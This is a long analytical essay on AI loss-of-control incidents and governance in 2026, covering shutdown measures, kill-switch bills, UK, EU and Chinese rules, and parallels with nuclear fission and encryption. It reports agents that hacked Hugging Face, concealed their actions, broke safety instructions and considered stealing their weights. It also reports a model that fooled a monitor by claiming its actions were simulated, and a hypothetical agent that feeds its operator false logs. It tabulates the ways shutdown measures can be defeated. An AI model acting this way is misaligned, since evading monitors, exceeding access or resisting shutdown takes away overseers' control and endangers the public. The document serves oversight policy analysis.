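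The critics are probably right that Palisade's success rates would be lower on well-defended networks. But that is less reassuring after the Hugging Face incident, in which agents broke into real companies by finding flaws nobody knew about. For a closed model, the largest missing step is stealing its own weights. OpenAI's agents had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, so the protection around the weights matters a great deal. Palisade also measured whether a copy started, which is little evidence of how long it would survive once someone tried to remove it.

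### A misaligned model or a careless company

On 21 September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, published a brief on the OpenAI incident. The press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), warns that stopping this incident is "no assurance" that people will keep control of more capable systems. The panel thinks basic security practices were neglected, but it is more troubled by the possibility that current training leads agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

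Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this shifts blame from the company to its product. In their view, the system did exactly what OpenAI built it to do. If a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few rules, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. They want companies to be legally liable for the damage, which can be done without settling whether AI might one day cause a catastrophe. They also warn against treating an agent's written reasoning as proof of what it intended.

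OpenAI's own findings strongly support them. The company already had software that monitors agents' reasoning, but was not using it on these evaluations. It says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The research model was also over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when OpenAI ran it with the instructions and controls used for ChatGPT. OpenAI ran these tests after the event, when it knew what to look for, but they suggest ordinary care would have prevented most of the harm.

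But carelessness doesn't explain everything. Some agents in the same situation refused to join the attack, so the set-up did not make it inevitable. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported another case in August in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a connection left open by mistake can't explain that case.

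Anthropic's change of mind shows that Tucker and colleagues are right to be wary of an agent's written reasoning. But Anthropic concluded that the reasoning had made Mythos 5 look more innocent than its behaviour did. When the company tested a new monitor on the transcript, the monitor accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated and missed the attack. Another Anthropic monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, did catch this kind of behaviour.

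Both explanations can be true. A company can be to blame for running an agent without safeguards, and the agent can still have learned habits that would defeat weaker safeguards later. Liability would give companies a reason to use the safeguards they already have, but it would not show whether those safeguards will work on the next model.

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI has since changed its rules for the most severe alerts, and now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took days to get from the internet into Hugging Face's servers. It would have helped in June only if someone had classed the alert as severe.

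## Whether a government could shut an AI system down in time

OpenAI could stop its agents because they were running on its own machines, but a government would usually have to get somebody else to act. The United States did this in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone, and it did so late on Friday 12 June. Fortune later reported that Anthropic restored access at the end of the month, after the government relaxed the controls.

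Anthropic controlled access to the models and obeyed the order. Officials would find it much harder to stop a system whose operator refused, had lost control of it, or didn't know anything was wrong.

### From monitoring to cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, describes six escalating measures for stopping an AI system that has escaped its operator's control. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

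| Measure | Who acts | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the business using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks and cancel its logins | Developer, cloud provider | It has logins that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
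| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to cut the data centre off | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, data-centre operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut off grid electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | The building has backup power, or the system uses machines outside the United States |

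Colgan and colleagues see signs in recent tests that AI agents may already be able to defeat the first two measures.

If each of the first five of the six measures failed half the time, and the failures were unrelated, all five would fail only about 3% of the time. But Colgan and colleagues warn that an AI could cause several failures at once. If it sent its operator false monitoring data, for example, nobody would know there was anything to shut down. It might also deceive or threaten the people who could order a shutdown.

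### A mid-sized firm's agent

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed frontier model and trains it further to carry out commercial cyber operations. It runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a data centre shared with other businesses. The model's developer can restrict what the firm builds and sells, but has no control over the agent or the machines it runs on.

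Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new logins for itself under the firm's account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can access. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the people trying to stop it. Meanwhile, it sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

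In a national catastrophe, officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside, but they would be less likely to do so in a serious but limited case like this one. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power fast enough. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts.

Even a lawful order to the electricity company to cut a data centre's power might not stop an AI system running there. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. To stop the generators as well, officials would probably need the operator's help or people inside the building. They could then disconnect only the machines running the AI system, which would spare the other businesses in the data centre. Cutting grid power therefore seems most useful for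 putting pressure on an operator who refuses to cooperate, because generators eventually run out of fuel.

The paper covers only American law and places where American frontier models are running. It also assumes that the system can't quickly move elsewhere. If an agent could set itself up on new machines faster than people could find it and issue an order, Colgan and colleagues think a shutdown would be unlikely to work. That assumption may not hold in their own example, where an agent with access to hundreds of organisations might find somewhere else to run. The agent would still need a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips, which many hospitals and utilities don't have.

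### When the system has spread worldwide

Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered a much worse situation, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. He looked for technical measures that could work worldwide and that the United States could in principle carry out quickly and alone, and examined three: a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and other AI programs that would fight the rogue one.

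A nuclear warhead exploded high above the ground produces a pulse that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions.

Nuclear explosions used to disable an AI system with an electromagnetic pulse would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one. The pulse might not destroy the right machines. A windowless building with metal walls would cut its strength to a tenth, and nobody could know the overall effect without trying it. The pulse could also wreck the electricity grid that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike. If officials knew which data centres to target,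 cutting off the electricity to those sites would do much less damage.

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and work together. One way to do this would be for all the largest network companies to withdraw, at the same time, the information they share about which addresses their networks can reach. Most of the internet would then become unreachable. But most of those companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes through smaller networks.

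Another method would target the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in American territory, so Vermeer considers this method more practical. However, many networks keep copies of the records, so it might take about a day for most lookups to fail. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

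Governments could also disconnect the internet's physical links. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest internet exchanges, where networks connect to one another, along with key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Disconnecting more would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and private cables and satellites would still carry some data. The outage would also harm hospitals, banks and emergency services. None of these methods would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

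The remaining option is to release other AI programs against the rogue AI. Programs that Vermeer calls "digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Either would have to be good at breaking into computers, and a program restricted enough for people to control might be too weak to win. The main advantage of either would be that governments could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are still highly speculative.

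Vermeer's results are bleak partly because he considered only what one country could do at short notice. He excluded local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, and he thinks governments that had planned together would have more options. His paper is therefore strong evidence against relying on a last-minute response, but weaker evidence that a well-prepared group of countries could do nothing.

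### Preparing for an emergency

Governments had done little of this preparation by mid-2025. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found that governments and companies did not agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs mattered most. Companies' safety policies had no clear thresholds for treating an incident as an emergency. Developers did most of the monitoring themselves, with few independent checks.

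Somani and colleagues want developers to write down who must tell whom when something goes wrong, and to practise the procedure regularly. They suggest governments consider making companies report incidents, protect employees who raise concerns, and track computing power. These measures would have been useful at OpenAI, where staff saw warning signs but did not pass them on or act on them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise for government, in which participants played senior national security officials and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

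Companies are trying to shorten the time between an alarm and a shutdown. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Such a procedure could act before staff understood an alert, but it would depend on a monitor that could be fooled, as one of Anthropic's was.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

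In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would give the federal government its own shutdown power. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, mentions the Hugging Face attack and the June order against Anthropic, for which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law".

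The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer others an AI system trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down.

The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include unintended conduct by an AI that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include an AI interfering with a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. The company would have to preserve the weights for investigators, and officials would check that it had obeyed. Fines for defying an order could reach $20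 million a day. A fine that large would strongly deter a company that only just qualified, since its $500 million a year in revenue from the system would come to about $1.4 million a day.

The bill may not cover the Hugging Face attack, which partly inspired it. It excludes incidents that occur during "structured testing", and the attack began in OpenAI's own tests. The government could argue that testing ended when the agents reached the public internet, but the text is unclear on this. The bill also covers only companies that offer the system to others, and OpenAI was not selling the research model behind most of the attack.

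The bill would also miss the case that Colgan and colleagues describe. A mid-sized firm would be unlikely to earn $500 million from its agent, and the developer, which might be large enough for the bill to cover, couldn't switch the agent off. The secretary could change the definitions by regulation, but the firm would still need a working way to stop the agent. Colgan and colleagues make a similar criticism of current proposals in general, which they think focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

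The bill was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, an article in Scientific American.

### Rules in California, the European Union and China

California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, but not to have a working off switch. An earlier bill would have required one, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that both the California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI mention loss of control.

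The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a stronger tool, since it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But the Commission would normally evaluate the model and talk to the company first, so this power may suit a dangerous product better than an attack already under way.

In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes the guide as part of a growing consensus that China should prepare for emergencies caused by AI. The guide advises companies but is not legally binding. Chinese rules from 2023 do require companies to stop their services from producing illegal content once they discover it, but an AI agent could escape without producing any such content.

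### Britain's refusal

In Britain, members of both houses of Parliament proposed a shutdown power in 2026. *Alex Sobel's amendment* to a cybersecurity bill would have let the government order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during an "AI security or operational emergency". Computer Weekly reported that the risks in question included attacks by hostile states, autonomous cyberattacks and a superintelligent AI that escaped human oversight.

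The UK government rejected the "kill switch" idea in September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking a model there would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The amendment could still go forward, but it was unlikely to become law without the government's support. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also thought the power would offer little protection, because British people would still be at the mercy of superintelligences built in the United States.

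A legal power to shut down British data centres probably would not stop an American superintelligence, but it would still be worth having. If a dangerous agent were running in a data centre near London, a lawful way to shut that building down would be useful whatever happened in California. Britain already has the authority to close unsafe factories within its borders, even though it cannot close those in other countries.

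Supporters of the power also worry about dependence on foreign companies. ITPro quoted one who called it a good first step but wanted the government to buy more British-built technology. The article also cited a survey in which 74% of respondents were worried about losing access to services, amid European fears that the American government could switch off cloud services. The June order had shown that the American government could cut off a model for customers everywhere without any British decision.

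On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, promises to pass the cybersecurity bill, which will extend security rules to data centres and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It does not mention a power to shut down AI systems.

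### Chips that need permission to run

A shutdown order works only if it reaches the right machines. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggests building chips that stop working unless the authorities keep sending them permission to run. "Every minute, some message must come in," he told Hall.

Such a chip could contain a key for checking digital signatures. The authority would sign each message with a matching secret key and include an expiry time, so that nobody could forge a message or reuse an old one. To stop a group of chips, the authority would only have to stop sending them messages. It would not need to find the building, persuade its owner or turn off its generators. This would also work on smuggled chips.

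How long each permission lasts would matter a great deal. If the authority's service worked 99.99% of the time, it would still be down for about 53 minutes a year. If permissions lasted one minute, almost every outage would stop all the chips that depended on the service, perhaps including some in hospitals. Permissions lasting a day would avoid most of these accidental shutdowns, but could give a rogue system a day to look for other machines. An hour might be a reasonable compromise for agents no faster than OpenAI's were in July, but faster agents would make it harder to choose a suitable length.

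The signing key would become a valuable target. Someone who stole it could keep a rogue system running, and someone who disabled the signing service could stop data centres all over the world. Several organisations could share control of the key to reduce these risks, though that might slow a legitimate shutdown. Like the location checks that Barnett proposes, the signal would not show what a chip was doing, so the authority would have to know which chips a system was using to avoid stopping many innocent users too.

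Countries might also refuse to buy chips that a foreign government could turn off. Nitzberg himself calls an AI kill switch "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

### Who should hold the switch

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published by the legal site Lawfare, object that lawmakers want kill switches without making clear who would use them, what they would shut off, or when this would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act specifies who would use them, but its provisions on what could be shut off and when leave room for abuse. An AI could meet the bill's definition of loss of control by pursuing any unintended goal, which might cover an ordinary software fault as well as an escape. The bill calls for the secretary to act in proportion to the incident, but a shutdown could still affect millions of people who had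 nothing to do with it.

The secretary would decide whether an incident had happened and what to do about it. A company that objected would first have to ask the same secretary to reconsider, or go to a federal appeals court. The request would not suspend the order, and the law would treat it as refused if the secretary did not answer within five days. The need for speed is a good reason to let an order take effect before an appeal, but it would be safer if an emergency order expired after a few days unless a judge extended it.

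The June order shows why outside review matters. Fortune reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the two weeks of talks with Anthropic as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. An official could use a standard that vague to punish a company for its politics or to help a competitor. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the switch would itself cause disaster. This claim seems too strong for a power to stop one company's model, but more plausible for a single switch connected to most of the world's AI chips.

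Vermeer worries instead that the people with a switch won't use it. Switching off one local system is easy, he told Hall: "You literally unplug a cable." But a company that does so loses money and may fall behind its competitors, and he thinks its incentives are "just not aligned" with using a switch. In "Can we just pull the plug?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly complain that companies found reasons to dismiss cases in which models had planned to steal their own weights.

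Companies sometimes stop, as OpenAI did for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. A government would lose less money than the company, but it would have its own reasons to wait, such as hospitals that rely on the model or a rival country that might pull ahead. Eran Kahana, a researcher at Stanford Law School, thinks companies have to decide in advance how they will respond. A rule that stopped a system automatically unless someone justified keeping it on would help with both companies' and governments' reluctance, because whoever wanted to continue would have to take responsibility for the risk.

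## How AI companies and governments depend on each other for control

A government usually has to rely on a company to shut down an AI system, and a company that wants its whole industry to slow down needs a government to restrain its rivals. Inventors and officials were in a similar position over nuclear fission and encryption.

### Szilard's appeal for silence

In early 1939, soon after chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom, the physicist Leo Szilard saw that the discovery might lead to a bomb. A bomb would work only if each atom that split released enough neutrons to split more atoms. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, suggesting that physicists should consider not publishing the result if anyone found those neutrons.

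Joliot's group found that splitting uranium atoms released neutrons, and published the result in March. Szilard and other physicists in New York held back their own papers for a few weeks and asked Joliot to do the same. He refused, saying the idea was reasonable but came too late because the American press had already heard about related work. Szilard's plan needed every group to agree, so Joliot's refusal ended it. In April, Joliot's group published an estimate of how many neutrons each split released, and within days two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible new explosive.

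Secrecy worked better from 1940, when American journals began sending papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Physicists withheld the finding that very pure graphite was suitable for a reactor because it could slow neutrons without absorbing many of them. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from American journals, took this as a sign of secret research, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

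In 1939 the physicists could decide what to publish, but they needed the government's money and factories to build the bomb, and they lost influence in return. The Army took over the project in 1942, and by 1945 the scientists could only give advice about the bomb. That June, a group of them in Chicago, including Szilard, wrote the Franck Report, which urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it against Japan. Four senior physicists advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use, and the United States bombed Hiroshima that August.

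### The fight over encryption

In the 1990s the American government wanted to hold back strong encryption, which many of its developers wanted to spread. Export law treated it as a weapon. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's code as a book, because the export rules did not stop people from sending books abroad, where readers could scan the pages.

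The government also tried to work through manufacturers. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), which would encrypt phone calls while government agencies held spare keys. Few companies or customers wanted it, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the spare keys. By 2000 the government had dropped most of its limits on exporting encryption.

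A published AI model spreads much as the encryption program PGP did, while the chips needed to train one are more like the materials for a nuclear bomb, which only a large industry could supply. The comparison with PGP can mislead because strong encryption mostly protected the people who obtained it, so its spread did far less harm than officials had feared. The spread of a dangerous AI model might do more harm.

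### Why no company can slow the others

The American government owned the atomic bomb project, but private companies build frontier AI. By 2022, companies were already releasing nearly all the significant new models, and universities only a few. Each company can slow its own work, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a company pausing alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer.

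The companies could agree to slow down, but American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Acting for the sake of safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

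In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement about how fast to advance could also protect the leading companies from competition. A law that set the same limit for everyone would have to pass Congress, but it would avoid this problem because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals.

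### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps towards what he calls "pacing the frontier". Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They would check its training methods as well as its finished models, and report incidents.
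2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step on its own. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. This was unusual agreement among competitors, although the first step barely slows them down. The second step would slow them more, and no company can take it alone.

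In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) answers "Not Dario Amodei". He thinks it matters that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter about the article, Karpf (2026) also criticizes Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. He argues that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, while an evaluator who is there by invitation has no such backing.

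Karpf is right about penalties, but evaluators could still be useful without them. A legislature can't punish a breach that nobody outside the company knows about, and evaluators could supply the evidence. Amodei also seems to accept that voluntary steps aren't enough. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation based on five principles. Under the first three, companies would have to assess the risks of their models, accept tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside them. Of the other two, which concern speed, one would set limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and the other would pace progress at the frontier.

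### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The Trump administration has preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 the president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

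- The company monitors what its models can do and how well they follow its intentions, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives all these reports and makes sure the company deals with them.

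The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies that signed already had several of the measures in place. The accord roughly covers the first three of Amodei's five principles and leaves out the two that would limit speed. None of the four layers gives an outsider the power to stop anything.

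The signers disagreed about what they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the same day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is accurate, the second layer could fail in the same way, because an internal team that finds a problem still needs someone senior to heed its warning.

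AI companies also face pressure from investors. Basu reports that Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic warned buyers in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Such a warning may make it easier for a company to justify a costly delay to investors later, but the company will still have to raise money to keep operating.

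### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Defense Department objected to Anthropic's limits on how the military could use its AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar wording, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's account. Amodei refused on 26 February.

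Hegseth then declared Anthropic's Claude models a "supply chain risk". On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove them within 180 days. It had made the designation under two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. But Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other power.

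On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) expected the court to agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work.

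The majority accepted that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would change Claude's design to make it refuse tasks the department considered necessary. The same ability to change a model after customers have started using it lets a developer correct or withdraw a dangerous one. A military that wants to be sure its AI will always work has a reason to demand a copy that the developer can't alter, but the developer then couldn't recall that copy if something went wrong.

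The dispute also shows that a company's refusal achieves little by itself. Amodei could refuse two uses of his own product, which gave him more say than the Franck Report scientists had, but the Pentagon could still look for another supplier.

### Weak codes and the NSA

The government depends on the companies to tell it what their models can do. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies say the public faces no immediate threat. They had first reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

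*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been in private talks with the administration since the summer. The companies' progress alarmed the NSA, partly because China might steal their work, and the administration asked them to pause. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA has since disputed accounts that it asked for a pause. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

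The companies are withholding their methods, as physicists did in 1940, but rivals can infer from their announcement that there is something to find, just as they could from the physicists' silence. This time, though, defenders can remove the danger by replacing the weak cryptography. The companies expect to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027. Millions of other organisations have to do the same, and the government is much better placed than the companies to persuade them. The NSA, which in the 1990s promoted an encryption chip with spare keys for the government, is now urging everyone to adopt stronger encryption quickly.

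This seems a fairly good example of cooperation. The companies made the discovery, the NSA had the expertise to judge it and the authority to warn others, and the public learned of the problem before any known attack. It worked because both sides wanted the same thing. A company would have had less reason to report a discovery that was profitable rather than alarming.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". If so, the American government already has some power to stop a model before release, despite an accord that leaves the companies to police themselves. VandeHei approves of this. But when officials use such a power in secret, outsiders cannot tell whether they stopped a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company that made it, and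 the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes the second possibility hard to dismiss.

### Models that stay inside

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article of 24 November (Mills, 2026), draws on more than two dozen sources who see a rapidly widening gap between AI's power and people's control over it. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

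Two dozen sources can't show what most employees think, but others have given similar warnings under their own names. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Jacob Coxon, who worked at both companies and resigned from Anthropic in September, as saying the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". They also cite Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads its alignment stress-testing. He put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

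Keeping a model inside the company prevents customers from misusing it and makes it easier to switch off. It does not make the model harmless, as Anthropic acknowledged to Axios. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running in OpenAI's internal tests. An unreleased model can also help build its successor. Outsiders would have less control over it, because many rules, including those in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, apply only when a company offers a model to others.

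### Who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every company, investor and regulator to answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can block a decision, and who is accountable for approving it? Who outside the organisation checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? An acceptable answer would name a person, give a date and a number that others can measure, and describe a way to stop that someone has used or tested.

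By that standard, the clearest refusal of 2026 was Amodei's to the Pentagon. He refused by name, on a known date, and kept to his decision when the government retaliated. But he was a chief executive refusing a customer. A harder test is whether an engineer can stop a training run that the chief executive wants to continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to halt the production line and nobody may punish them for it. The employees who spoke to Axios apparently had no similar way to stop work, or did not trust the one they had.

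Outside evaluators can warn about an AI company's actions but have no power to stop them. The NSA apparently has that power but does not explain its decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent supervisor who could stop a company and explain why. As a first step, a company would record who made each important decision and who objected, and publish a summary. It could do this without revealing technical secrets or waiting for its rivals. Contracts and laws would follow. The researchers examined fifty older safeguards, including referees and second signatures, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted alone.

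That is a sensible place to start, though a company could easily name someone who has no real independence. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise this danger, writing that "the name is decoration" if the record can change nothing.

Their third question is the hardest to answer. They want companies to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. Suppose a company finishes a model every six weeks, and its only team of evaluators needs ten weeks to check each one. After a year, the company has built eight models and the team has checked four. If a speed limit made the company wait for each check before starting the next model, it would build about three models a year, and the team would check them all. With a second team, the evaluators could keep up without a limit, but each result would arrive four weeks after the company had finished the next model, which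 it might have built with the help of the one still being checked.

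## Whether rival states would restrain AI together

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States offered to hand the most dangerous parts of atomic energy to an international body. The idea came from the Acheson-Lilienthal report. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority, led the panel that wrote it for a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped much of it.

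The panel didn't think inspectors could police atomic industries that countries ran for themselves. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what its owners intended. The panel proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium mines and run every plant that enriched uranium or made plutonium. Countries could keep safer activities, such as medical research with radioactive materials. Inspectors would then have an easier job, because any enrichment plant the Authority didn't run would be illegal whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world, so no country could get them all by seizing those on its own soil.

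President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added that violators should face swift punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

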